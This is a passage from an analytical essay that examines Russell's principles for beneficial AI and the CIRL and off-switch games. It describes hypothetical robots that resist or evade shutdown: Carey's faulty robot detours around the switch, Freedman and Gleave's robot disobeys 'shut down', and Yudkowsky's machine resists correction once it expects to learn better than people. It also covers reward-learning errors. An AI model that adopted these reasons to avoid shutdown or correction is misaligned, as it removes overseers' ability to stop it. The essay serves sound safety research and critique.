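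| The players agree on a code beforehand | No | No, because the switch has a fixed effect | Partly, in models where she ignores the robot |
| The robot knows how preferences produce behavior | No, only that there is some connection | Yes, since it trusts her to stop only mistakes | Disputed |

### When Harriet doesn't know what she wants

In his informal argument for deference, Russell treats Harriet's pressing the switch as proof that Robbie was about to do something wrong. The argument works only if she knows what she wants. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that she does, "or so we assume, in this simple case".

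None of the three principles includes this premise. A critic who attacks it is attacking the case for the principles, and a defender can't answer simply by replacing CIRL with a better game.

The model assumes that people know their own preferences, but Russell himself later says this isn't always true. He has avoided tasting durian, which some people love and others compare to sewage, and he doesn't know whether he would like it. People can also be wrong about their preferences. Harriet might avoid durian and then love it when someone slips it into her fruit salad. Or she might have no idea whether she would like it, while a robot learns from her genes that she would hate it.

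He says that such uncertainty causes no particular problems for his approach, because algorithms that allow for it already exist. They do, including one for the assistive bandit, but they don't save this argument, because the robot in the bandit problem sometimes helps by overriding the woman's choice.

In the hotel example, the 8 points that Robbie gained by asking Harriet came entirely from her knowledge, which the premise assumes. If she knew no more than he does about whether she would like the hotel, she would also estimate its value at +10 and approve. Waiting would then be worth 10 to Robbie, the same as booking at once. If she knew less than he does and refused unfamiliar hotels out of prejudice, he would lose by asking.

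A weaker premise would repair the argument. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, CIRL's lead author, told Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI risk, that a robot has an incentive to accept oversight if it is unsure how good its action is and the human is more likely to switch it off when the action is bad. Harriet doesn't have to know her preferences fully, as long as her decisions track them well enough. But then how much the robot defers depends on how well people know their own preferences, and none of the principles settles that.

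### Advice and a claim about safety

Russell offers the three principles as advice to developers, but he also claims that following them will make machines safe. He writes in *Human Compatible* that the approach should eventually lead to machines that pose "no threat to us, no matter how intelligent they are". *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* claims only that uncertainty about objectives is "crucial" to building provably beneficial systems of any intelligence, not that it is enough to make them safe.

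One counterexample can refute a sweeping claim about safety, but it isn't enough to reject advice, because people have to compare advice with the alternatives. A critic must show that another approach works better or that nobody can follow the advice, perhaps because developers can't give a trained system the aim it recommends.

The same result can count against the safety claim and in favor of the advice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* has a simpler version of the file-deletion example, with only two operating systems. Again only the user knows her system and only the assistant knows the type of code, and all four combinations are equally likely:

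| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The pair averages 1 if the assistant always asks, and only 0.5 if it never asks, as a machine with a fixed objective would. They do best, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So a machine that follows the principles will sometimes give its user no chance to stop it. But it still does better than the machine with a fixed objective, which gives anyone choosing between the two a reason to follow Russell's advice.

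Neth similarly considers his criticism compatible with the broad idea that people should teach machines as they go along instead of giving them a particular reward function to maximize, but he thinks this idea needs better foundations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented CIRL as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem", the problem of getting a machine's values to match those of the people around it. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes assistance games as the "specific technical implementation" of a general proposal from Russell's research center. If assistance games were only an implementation, a flaw in the game would also be a flaw in the system being proposed.

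Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that CIRL is meant to be the simplest case. He didn't think building the AI systems of the time as solutions to assistance games would meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because their inference methods couldn't track the right kinds of uncertainty. He expected the models to help researchers see which problems to work on and which designs were likely to fail.

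One of the uses he describes depends on the model being unrealistic. A human and a robot who coordinate perfectly do at least as well as any real pair in the same situation. If even they do badly because the human can't convey enough of what she wants, no real pair will do better without more interaction. For this reason, an idealized model's negative results often carry over to real machines more easily than its positive ones.

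### A prediction that can fail

After extending the off-switch game to include human error and a penalty for asking, Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that he is confident "the essential connection between helpful, deferential behavior and machine uncertainty about human preferences" will survive further complications. This is a prediction about models that nobody had yet worked out, and it could be wrong.

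What would refute Russell's claim of a connection between uncertainty and deference depends on what "connection" means. A useful reading is that, other things being equal, a machine that is less sure of people's preferences will be more willing to let them decide. Russell can't mean that an uncertain machine always defers, since he has just said that Robbie will defer less to Harriet if she acts irrationally. If he means only that uncertainty sometimes gives a machine a reason to defer, almost nothing could refute him.

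New, unpublished calculations show that this holds in the off-switch game for one kind of human and fails for another. First, let Harriet make mistakes at the same rate whatever the hotel is worth. Keep the hotel's average value μ at 10 and vary only how uncertain Robbie is. If L is the expected loss from bad hotels, the expected gain from good ones is μ + L, and the threshold formula becomes:

highest error rate at which Robbie waits = L / (μ + 2L)

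The error rate Robbie tolerates rises with L. It is 10 percent with a prior from −10 to +30, 31 percent with Russell's prior from −40 to +60, and 40 percent with a prior from −90 to +110. More uncertainty makes Robbie more deferential, as Russell predicts.

Suppose Harriet judges perfectly when a hotel is worth between −30 and +30 to her, but tosses a coin when it is better or worse than that, because such hotels are too unfamiliar to her. With the narrowest prior, waiting is worth 11.25 and booking at once is worth 10, so Robbie waits. With Russell's prior, Robbie's greater uncertainty makes him less deferential. Booking is still worth 10 but waiting is worth only 9.5, so he books without asking.

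Evidence that people generally judge worst when the most is at stake, as this second Harriet does, would therefore count heavily against Russell's prediction. The usual choice rule instead assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Both patterns probably occur. Almost anyone can tell that a house fire is bad, but it is much harder to judge a plan whose effects will take fifty years to appear.

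*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, is a more direct test. It finds that a less informed assistant may ask less often, which counts against the prediction. It would be a weak defence to say that the assistant in the file-deletion games is unsure about the user's computer and not about what she wants, because the mathematics treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike.

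Calling uncertainty "essential" is a further claim, which would be false if machines could defer just as reliably without it. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested telling a robot to fetch the coffee *while not disabling its off switch*, but Russell replies that the robot could obey and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt another alternative from work by Elliott Thornley. Their machine ranks outcomes within a task but has no preference between futures in which its tasks change at different times, so it would not reliably tend to cause or prevent a change of task. They admit that nobody knows how to build such a machine at scale. If someone worked out how, uncertainty would be only one of several ways to get a machine to defer.

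### Can the model take all the blame?

Failures can count against the principles even if defenders can blame each one on an auxiliary assumption, because each condition they add narrows the claim about safety. "Machines built on the principles will defer to people" might become "they will defer to people who rarely make mistakes, know everything relevant that the machine knows, and can answer without time or effort". With enough conditions, the claim no longer covers any machine that anyone is likely to build. The safety claim would then have failed, even if no single result refuted it.

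A replacement assumption also needs independent support. Adding human error to the off-switch game was a good change because people do make mistakes and because the new model yields an error rate that researchers could compare with how people actually behave. An assumption adopted only to restore a theorem has neither advantage. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that when a proof of safety fails, researchers should resist the temptation to strengthen its assumptions and should improve the design instead. For example, they should make sure that a machine has no incentive to change its code, rather than just assume that the code will stay fixed.

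Russell labels a few assumptions "otherwise we might as well go home". One is that the universe follows reasonably constant laws, which is safe enough to assume because no machine could learn otherwise. Another is that people care about what happens, meaning they have roughly coherent and more or less stable preferences about the future. This second assumption needs testing because the first principle depends on it and critics dispute it. Russell leaves it partly open to criticism himself, calling the changeability of preferences a serious challenge to the idea of provably beneficial AI.

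### Keeping the game without the preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute that assumption, but they don't think the work is pointless without it. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and that some preferences are unacceptable. They want an AI system to meet standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and they want its stakeholders to agree on these standards. They therefore reject the first principle, but their view could leave much of CIRL intact.

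The game would need a new meaning for θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call θ a "generalized parameter" of the reward function, and none of their proofs requires it to measure anyone's preferences. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that θ could represent a welfare function of the kind moral philosophers discuss. He added that θ might then be connected to behavior in an incredibly complicated way, and that it might no longer be reasonable to assume the human knows θ. People who think animals matter in their own right could also keep the game and let θ include animal welfare.

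Suppose a robot answers the phone on a hospital ward and doesn't know how much it may tell patients' relatives. Let θ be the ward's confidentiality rule, which the nurse knows. The robot can learn the rule by watching her take calls, and can pass doubtful calls to her. The off-switch proof still holds, because it requires only a shared payoff and a human who knows it and acts on it. But we now have to assume that the nurse is conscientious enough to follow the rule even when she would rather gossip, whereas if θ stood for her own preferences, we could assume that she pursues it out of self-interest.

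Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not keep the game for every purpose, because they also object to reward functions. A reward function gives each outcome a single number, which implies that people can trade any of their values against any other. The researchers accept this for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality, but they reject it for an assistant with a broad role in someone's life. If such an assistant added up rewards across all its tasks, it would have an incentive to persuade its user to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy. They grant that uncertainty about the utility function might prevent such incentives, but would rather not depend on it.

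## Does deference survive a wrong prior or the end of learning?

A machine that defers because it is uncertain loses its reason to defer as it learns. In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether Robbie will eventually know so much about Harriet that he stops deferring to her. Russell answers "yes and yes", because this can happen in two ways.

If Robbie becomes certain of Harriet's preferences and is right, his certainty is harmless. Suppose a paperclip is worth 12¢ to Harriet and a staple 88¢. Robbie will eventually learn those values, as long as his prior gave them any nonzero probability. He will then do exactly what she would have done in his place. She will never want to switch him off, so it makes no difference to her whether he would let her.

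A very small probability can be enough, but a probability of zero will stay at zero. Suppose Robbie starts by giving the truth one chance in a million, and each of Harriet's choices is twice as likely under the truth as under his favorite hypothesis. Twenty choices multiply the odds of the truth by about a million, which makes the two hypotheses about equally likely.

The harmful case is a prior that rules out the true value. Suppose Robbie is sure from the start that a paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢ to Harriet, when its true value to her is 12¢. He will become more and more certain that it is worth 25¢. He will then stop asking permission, like a machine with a fixed but wrong objective.

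### Certain and wrong

A note in the book explains why his beliefs settle on 25¢. Harriet sometimes makes mistakes, but she is less likely to make costlier ones. Robbie offers her four paperclips for one staple. She refuses because the paperclips are worth 48¢ to her and the staple 88¢. Robbie thinks that four paperclips are worth at least a dollar to her and a staple at most 75¢, so he sees her refusal as a mistake whatever value he considers possible. The mistake costs her 25¢ if a paperclip is worth 25¢, and 50¢ if a paperclip is worth 30¢. Since the less costly mistake is more likely, her refusal shifts his beliefs toward 25¢, as does every later refusal.

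A new, unpublished calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose Robbie thinks that Harriet refuses a trade that would gain her g cents with probability 1/(1 + exp(g/25)). She would then refuse this trade 27 percent of the time if a paperclip were worth 25¢, and 12 percent of the time if it were worth 30¢. Ten refusals in a row multiply the odds of 25¢ against 30¢ by about 3,400. Robbie is now nearly sure that the trade would gain her 25¢ and that she refused it ten times by mistake. If he can trade on her behalf without asking, he will, and she will lose 40¢ each time.

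Even on Robbie's best hypothesis, the chance of ten refusals in a row was only about two in a million, which was a warning sign. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses he started with, so it makes the best of them more probable even when all of them predict her behavior badly.

Russell's remedy is never to rule out preferences that are logically possible. This is easy when a single number describes the preference. Harriet might even pay to get rid of staples, and Robbie can allow for that with a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every range of values, including negative ones. It is harder when her preference varies, for example if she values paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends. If Robbie learned her average over the week, he would settle on about 31¢, which is too high on weekdays and too low at weekends.

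The worst omissions are things that nobody thought to list. If Robbie's prior covered attributes such as sea level, rainfall and hurricanes, but not the color of the sky, he would turn the sky orange without hesitation to improve the climate slightly. Russell therefore wants a prior that allows for an unlimited number of unknown attributes. When Harriet's choices, like her ten refusals, make no sense in terms of the attributes Robbie knows, he could infer that something else matters to her and try to work out what it is. Russell knew of no working example of such a robot in 2019, but he thought the idea fitted machine learning research at the time.

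### When the truth is in the prior

Even if Robbie initially gives Harriet's true preferences some probability, he can end up rejecting them if he is wrong about how her preferences produce her behavior. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this can happen even with unlimited data and a perfectly sensible human.

In the opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is her reason, a helpful assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that mistakes the means for an end will cook more vegetables.

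Their mathematical example has three states. A machine spends most of its time in a common state, which is worth 0 per step. Occasionally it gets from there to a second state, which is worth −1 but leads directly to the goal. The goal has a large reward, and afterwards the machine returns to the common state. The machine can also choose to stay in the second state for any number of steps.

This is fragile, as an example with new numbers shows. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the machine has a 1 in 50 chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full round then takes 52 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. Now suppose the machine's reward function is right except that it values the second state at +0.4 instead of −1, an error of only 1.4 in a game where the goal is worth 20. Staying in the second state appears to earn 0.4 per step, while going round appears to earn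 20.4/52, or about 0.39. The machine therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Errors like this arise in a common method of learning rewards, in which people choose between short clips of behavior. People judge a clip partly by what is likely to happen next, but the method assumes that they consider only the rewards in it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given enough one-step clips, the learned reward for each state equals a constant plus the state's *value*, the future reward a person expects from it. In the three-state example, the machine then stays in the second state forever unless the goal's reward is very small.

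Something similar has happened in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the same error could make a machine avoid shutdown. If people want the machine to shut down, it may learn to assign reward to each step towards shutdown, and stay on to keep taking those steps.

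These machines maximize a single learned reward function, so they don't follow the second principle. But a Bayesian robot with the same wrong theory of human choice would end up with the same reward function, even though the true one was among the candidates from the start, and more data would only make it more confident. Russell's harmless case therefore requires a correct model of behavior as well as a broad enough prior. Marklund and Van Roy earlier proposed a model in which people do consider the future, which would correct this particular mistake, but they doubt that anyone can separate means from ends perfectly.

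### An error in the reward function

Carey (2017) asks in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* whether a robot that learns from people will still shut down when its code contains an error. A human recommends an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

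One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Its prior for θ is correct, but it doesn't allow for an error in its formula. It therefore chooses the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it learns about θ. One time in twenty the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The average is therefore negative even if every other outcome is worth the maximum of 2.

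Carey then adds an off switch. After the robot chooses the risky action, it enters a state where the human can still tell it to shut down, for a payoff of 0. For each version of the game, Carey asks whether the human has any strategy with a positive average payoff.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does when the human wants it off | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No off switch | Takes the risky action | Negative |
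| Robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores the instruction | Negative |
| Code forces the robot to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 with a simple strategy |
| Code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the switch | Takes a detour around the switch | Negative |
| Robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the working robot | 0 |
| Shutdown pays as much as carrying on, and the detour is slightly worse | Shuts down | Positive again |
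| Shutdown pays as much as carrying on, and the detour is slightly better | Takes the detour | Negative |

The 0.9 comes from recommending the safe action and then telling any robot that disobeys to shut down. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0. This fails if the robot can avoid the switch, because it knows that people sometimes make mistakes and that only staying away from the switch guarantees it won't be shut down. The last two versions use *utility indifference*, an earlier proposal to compensate the machine for whatever it would lose by shutting down. The machine then has no strong reason either way, so a trivial gain, such as another use for the switch's parts, can decide what it does.

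Carey measures these robots against the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a *corrigible* machine, one that cooperates with correction. The machine should have an incentive to shut down when people press the shutdown button, no incentive to prevent them from pressing it, and no incentive to press the button itself. It should build other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands. Together, the failed versions of the game violate all four conditions.

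None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. The negative payoffs also depend on how common the sign error is. By a new calculation, the human's payoff in the first two versions would be positive if fewer than about 6 percent of robots had the error. But the robot's learned reason to shut down would still achieve nothing, because the working robot doesn't need the switch and the faulty one ignores it.

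Any design will fail if somebody programs it wrongly, as defenders could point out. But a shutdown button is there for when something else has gone wrong, and Carey says it should not depend on flawless code in the rest of the machine.

Testing the robot's model of people first won't necessarily solve the problem. Under one proposal, the robot obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts people's instructions, and goes on obeying if the model does badly. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. When the human chooses the good action every time, the robot sees only the same action being repeated, concludes that its model is perfect, and then performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later command to shut down.

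Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small, simple module whose code people can check rigorously. The module must be able to override the rest of the system. The system must have some small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. These requirements should hold even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks researchers could describe such a system within CIRL, but doesn't describe one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported Carey's work. Its announcement, *New paper*, presents the module as an additional safeguard that is needed even if the machine learns its utility function.

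### More than one round

A robot with no errors may also refuse to shut down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows this with a modified off-switch game. The game has many rounds, and the human's command no longer physically stops the robot, so the robot has to decide whether to obey.

Suppose a game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, A and B. The robot proposes A, and the human, who can only say "go ahead" or "shut down", says "shut down". The robot correctly concludes that A is bad. In a one-round game it would have no reason to stay on, but here it can do nothing for the rest of this round and propose B in the next. Even if B has only a 1 percent chance of being worth 1 per round and is otherwise worth 0, staying on has an expected value of about 1, while shutting down is worth 0.

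The problem here is that the human's answer is ambiguous. If she can also say "wait", she will say it when A is bad but another action might be good. "Shut down" then means that nothing else is worth trying, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

Human error is harder to deal with. The robot may propose a plan that covers many rounds, and the human is more likely to misjudge a longer plan, which gives the robot more reason to ignore her. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small, simple steps. But then she has to answer far more questions, and if she gets 1 percent of them wrong, she has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 100 questions.

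If questions take up people's time, the best robot will sometimes act without asking, though it may still shut down when told to. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. They note that the disobedient robots in their examples typically pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected, which would prevent an immediate catastrophe. This is true of their examples, but Carey's robot continues the action the human wants to stop.

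A commenter on the post argued that Freedman and Gleave had focused on the wrong assumption. In the commenter's view, human mistakes are mostly harmless if the robot knows exactly what kinds of mistakes the person makes, and the real danger is a robot with a wrong model of her. The commenter also doubted that people can safely judge small steps, since someone asked to approve each bit a robot sends over the internet may have no idea what all the bits together will do. The reply agreed on both points and added that CIRL treats "make paperclips" as a single action, though a designer could as easily choose "build a paperclip factory" or "bend this wire". It favored robots that stay uncertain about their model of people, or that don't need one, because a perfect model seems out of reach.

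The commenter's deeper objection was that CIRL lets people correct the robot's beliefs about what they want, but not the rules by which it forms those beliefs.

### The argument from full updating

Yudkowsky developed this objection into a general argument that uncertainty about values doesn't make a machine corrigible. His argument, in the Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference*, starts from a case in which uncertainty seems to work.

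A machine thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is the right one, and no single outcome does well by all of them. It believes that people act more or less according to the right one. It has begun to favor U₁ when it sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, and that U₂ and U₃ are now equally likely. It could pick one of them, look for a compromise, or shut down and leave matters to people. Let c be the outcome of the best compromise, and let h₂ and h₃ be what people would achieve by themselves if U₂ or U₃ were right. Shutting down beats the compromise if

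½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃)

People don't have to be as capable as the machine for this to hold. Suppose that the machine could score 100 if it knew the right function, that picking the wrong one scores 0, and that the best compromise scores 50 on both. If people would score 60 by themselves, the machine should shut down. (If U₂ wanted only paperclips and U₃ only staples, a universe with half of each might be such a good compromise that the machine would prefer it to shutting down.)

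Yudkowsky objects that the machine could instead avoid being shut down, find out which function is right, and then maximize that one. In the example, this would score 100 minus any loss from finding out, so the machine has a reason to resist shutdown unless that loss would be more than 40.

The argument has four premises:

1. What people do depends on which utility function is right, so their behavior is evidence about it.
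2. The machine can gather this evidence if it stays on.
3. The machine expects that it will then do better by the right function than people would without it.
4. The machine can foresee this before it has gathered the evidence.

If all four hold, the machine already has a reason to resist being shut down while it is still uncertain, so it may stop deferring long before it stops learning.

Making the machine believe that it can never find out which function is right would not preserve its deference. It was willing to shut down only because it thought people's behavior depended on the right function, which means it can learn about that function by watching them. If nothing it could observe would tell it more, it has no reason to leave the decision to people. It will instead maximize the average of the remaining functions, as Russell says of any uncertainty that can never be resolved.

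Let T be the utility function the machine would maximize after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably collect. According to Yudkowsky, a sufficiently intelligent machine will be about as willing to accept correction as one given T as a fixed objective. This does no harm if T is close to what people want. Otherwise, the machine will have reasons to resist both shutdown and any change to its prior, because a different prior would lead it to maximize something other than T.

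### Russell's replies

In 2022 Astral Codex Ten published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about this argument. The blog gives its own example of a machine that is convinced people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favorite color, and is unsure only about the color. The machine asks people which color they prefer, and when they answer red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

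Russell objected that this machine is certain of something terrible, which requires a prior that gave everything else a probability of zero. The example then shows only that a machine with a fixed objective has no incentive to let people switch it off, as he had always said. He proposed a broader prior as the solution.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can write down a broad enough prior. He expects that any rule people now know how to state will leave the machine, once it has stopped finding useful evidence, with an average utility function far from human values. The machine may still be uncertain when it stops learning, because it will stop once further evidence is worth less than the effort of gathering it. Carey adds that nobody can compute Bayesian updates over all possible worlds and value functions, so real machines will use shortcuts, and any shortcut could leave out something that matters.

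Russell also argued that a small error would do little harm. Suppose the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that differs by 0.1 percent, meaning that people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had. That would probably be far better than what they could achieve unaided. This argument is right, but it defines the size of the error by how much utility people lose. Designers can't assume that a nearly correct reward function will produce a nearly correct result. In the three-state example, mixing just over 7 percent of value into the true reward is enough to produce the worst possible outcome.

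Russell's most direct reply draws on the off-switch game. The extra option, staying on and observing, is itself an action the machine can propose, and the theorem implies that the machine never loses by letting people veto it. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to worry about it, but if it might do harm, for instance because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine has a reason to ask.

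Whether this reply works depends on what the machine learns from a veto. In the off-switch game, the human knows what the proposed action is worth and stops it only if it is worse than shutting down. A machine that believed this about its programmers would treat their reaching for the switch as evidence that staying on would end badly, and would let them press it. Yudkowsky's machine treats it only as evidence against U₁. It still expects to reach the right answer later and to act on it better than people could, so it must think the programmers are underestimating it. The third premise therefore contradicts the theorem's assumption about the human. That doesn't refute the premise, because real programmers can't know everything that a more capable machine would do.

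People may reach for the off switch because they think the machine's whole way of learning is faulty. To defer for the same reason, the machine would have to believe that its conclusions will be wrong even after it has allowed for people's belief that they are wrong. Arbital compares this to a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose. Arbital leaves open whether anyone could build a machine that reasons this way.

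Some defenders accept that a fully informed machine will not defer, but deny that it needs to. Russell considers this case harmless, and Yudkowsky agrees that people could safely leave such a machine to act by itself. He adds that building it would be different from building a machine that accepts correction. If its programmers had left out one line of code, it would not let them add it. Russell and Yudkowsky therefore agree about what would happen with a good enough prior, but disagree about whether anyone can provide one and what to rely on until then.

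Another reply is that learning may never end. CIRL assumes that θ is fixed, but people change, so a machine that tried to keep up with them would always have something new to learn and would keep asking questions. It might still not obey the answers, because a machine can go on learning from people while preventing them from switching it off. Neth's point about the confident Robbie applies here too, since a machine can want to hear what Harriet thinks without letting her decide.

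### The same gap in the informal argument

The second principle does not guarantee that the robot's prior includes the truth or that the robot stays uncertain as it learns. Russell's informal argument depends on both conditions, as CIRL does, so the problem is not limited to the formal model. A robot that defers because it could be doing something wrong has to assign some probability to the error it is actually making, and it still has to be uncertain when somebody reaches for the switch.

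The Robbie who was sure that a paperclip was worth at least 25¢ followed all three principles. His only objective was to satisfy Harriet's preferences, he began uncertain about them, and he learned about them only from what she did. Yet he ended up ready to make a trade she had refused ten times. Harriet behaved sensibly throughout, and the example doesn't involve any code the two had agreed on, so the gap is in the principles and the informal case for them, as well as in the game.

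Strengthening the second principle so that the machine must *always* be uncertain about human preferences would not guarantee deference. If no evidence can resolve the uncertainty, the machine will average over the possible preferences and act on the result. Resolvable uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but not necessarily to obey them. To guarantee deference, the principle would have to require the machine to always treat a person's decision to stop it as more reliable than its own judgment. Russell would not want that in general, because the person might be a toddler in a self-driving car.

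The gap weakens Russell's claim about safety more than it weakens his advice. If people wrongly told a machine that paperclips are worth 25¢, it would make the bad trade from the first day. Robbie asks first, and Harriet's ten refusals give anyone watching a chance to notice that his model of her is wrong. But this helps only if people can still correct him then, and a machine that foresees where its learning will lead may already have a reason to stop them.

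Carey's small module would protect people even if the prior was wrong, but it is hard to reconcile with the first principle, which says that the machine's *only* objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine is supposed to have some incentive to keep the module even if its reward function is wrong. That incentive can't come from its estimate of what people want, because the estimate may be wrong, so it would have to be a separate aim.

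## Do people have preferences that their behavior can reveal?

Most of the machines that have gone wrong so far were mistaken about preferences that somebody had. Harriet valued a paperclip at 12¢, for example, and a robot with a better prior would have found that out. Some critics doubt that even a perfect robot could always discover people's preferences. The same behavior may fit opposite preferences equally well, and on some questions people may have no preference to discover. The preferences they do have may change, and the machine itself may change them. These criticisms concern the first and third principles, so a better game alone can't address them.

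### One set of choices, opposite preferences

Suppose Harriet turns down a bet on a coin toss that would win her $150 or lose her $100. Perhaps she really does mind losses more than she enjoys gains. If a lost dollar matters twice as much to her as a dollar won, the bet is worth

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25

and she was right to refuse. Or perhaps she values every dollar equally, but panic makes her choose exactly as if losses counted double. The bet was then worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = +25, and refusing it was a mistake. A robot that invests her savings should avoid such bets in the first case and take them in the second.

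Robbie can't tell the two explanations apart by watching her turn down more bets, because both predict every refusal. If he starts at even odds between them, he stays there. Asking her permission doesn't help either, since she would say no in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot determine anyone's preferences. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which contains all her skills and biases and turns any reward function into behavior. Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that produces what she actually does, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces her actual behavior.

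The theorem assumes the machine is given what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. Many reward functions also fit the same behavior in ordinary IRL, but an observer can narrow them down by watching a rational person in enough different settings.

A planner that ignores what Harriet wants may seem contrived, and it fails Russell's test that a preference must make a difference to some choice, real or imaginary. But his test doesn't exclude a planner that reliably does the opposite of what would serve her. Any explanation of Harriet's behavior can be reversed by using such a planner and giving her the opposite preferences. The reversed explanation makes the same predictions, and her preferences affect her choices just as much as before.

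Opposite preferences can fit the same choice even if the person is rational. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Her call fits two reward functions that, in this hand, are exact negatives of each other. She may want the money, and judge from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he does have them.

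The possible losses are large. Suppose that the best plan for a robot is worth 10 to Harriet, the worst is worth −10, and the robot's plan is worth 4, which is 6 short of the best. If her preferences are reversed, the best plan is still worth 10, but the robot's plan is worth −4 and falls short by 14. The two shortfalls add up to 20 whatever plan the robot picks, so one of them is always at least 10. For any plan, some reward function fits her behavior and makes the plan's shortfall at least half the largest possible.

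### Do simpler explanations win?

Scientists face a similar difficulty because many theories fit any set of data. They deal with it by preferring simple theories, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether it helps here, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough to reproduce the person's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself. Three empty explanations are hardly any longer than that:

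| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows a fixed script |
| One point for each thing that she in fact does | She takes the action with the most points |
| To lose a point for each thing that she in fact does, and so to do anything else | She takes the action with the fewest points |

A sensible explanation of people's behavior has to include more detail than an empty one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Anyone who calls this a bias has to state how strong it is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Because these details make the sensible explanation more complex, Occam's razor favors the empty ones.

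Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this with examples like this one. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. It is more certain that an explanation and its reverse have nearly the same length, since a programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs. A measure that also counts running time is no better at picking out the sensible explanation.

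A designer can rule out the reversed explanations by assuming that people don't reliably do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*, meaning a belief, not drawn from observation, about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

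This agreement has limits. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. When psychologists gave people a well-known puzzle about gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Everybody can reject the idea that Harriet wants to lose her savings, but sensible people differ on whether her dislike of losses is a preference or a mistake.

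### Where does a model of the mind get its evidence?

Russell answers that a machine must take into account how people actually think if it is to avoid concluding that a losing chess player wanted to lose. It would also have to account for the way people organize their lives in layers. Someone typing a word is also writing an introduction and finishing an essay, and she never compares all the possible sequences of words. The machine has to identify what she is in the middle of doing in order to interpret a keystroke.

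This answer is correct but incomplete. Chess shows how to build a model of how people make mistakes. The rules define winning, and nearly everyone who plays is trying to win. Chess programs can calculate good moves, so a researcher can compare millions of human moves with better ones and learn when people go wrong. Experimenters can do something similar in the laboratory by paying people to reach a goal.

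In each case the researcher learns about the mistakes by already knowing the goal. The evidence about human error is best in such cases, but they are also where a machine has the least need to infer goals. A man who leaves a secure job to start a risky business may be short-sighted, or he may love independence. No program can calculate his best move, because that depends on his goals, which the machine has to infer. The machine can assume that people misjudge careers the way they misjudge chess positions, but that assumption doesn't come from his behavior.

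Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general assumption, *resource rationality*, which is that people make good use of their limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A machine built on this assumption will predict some mistakes and not others, and will give more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer.

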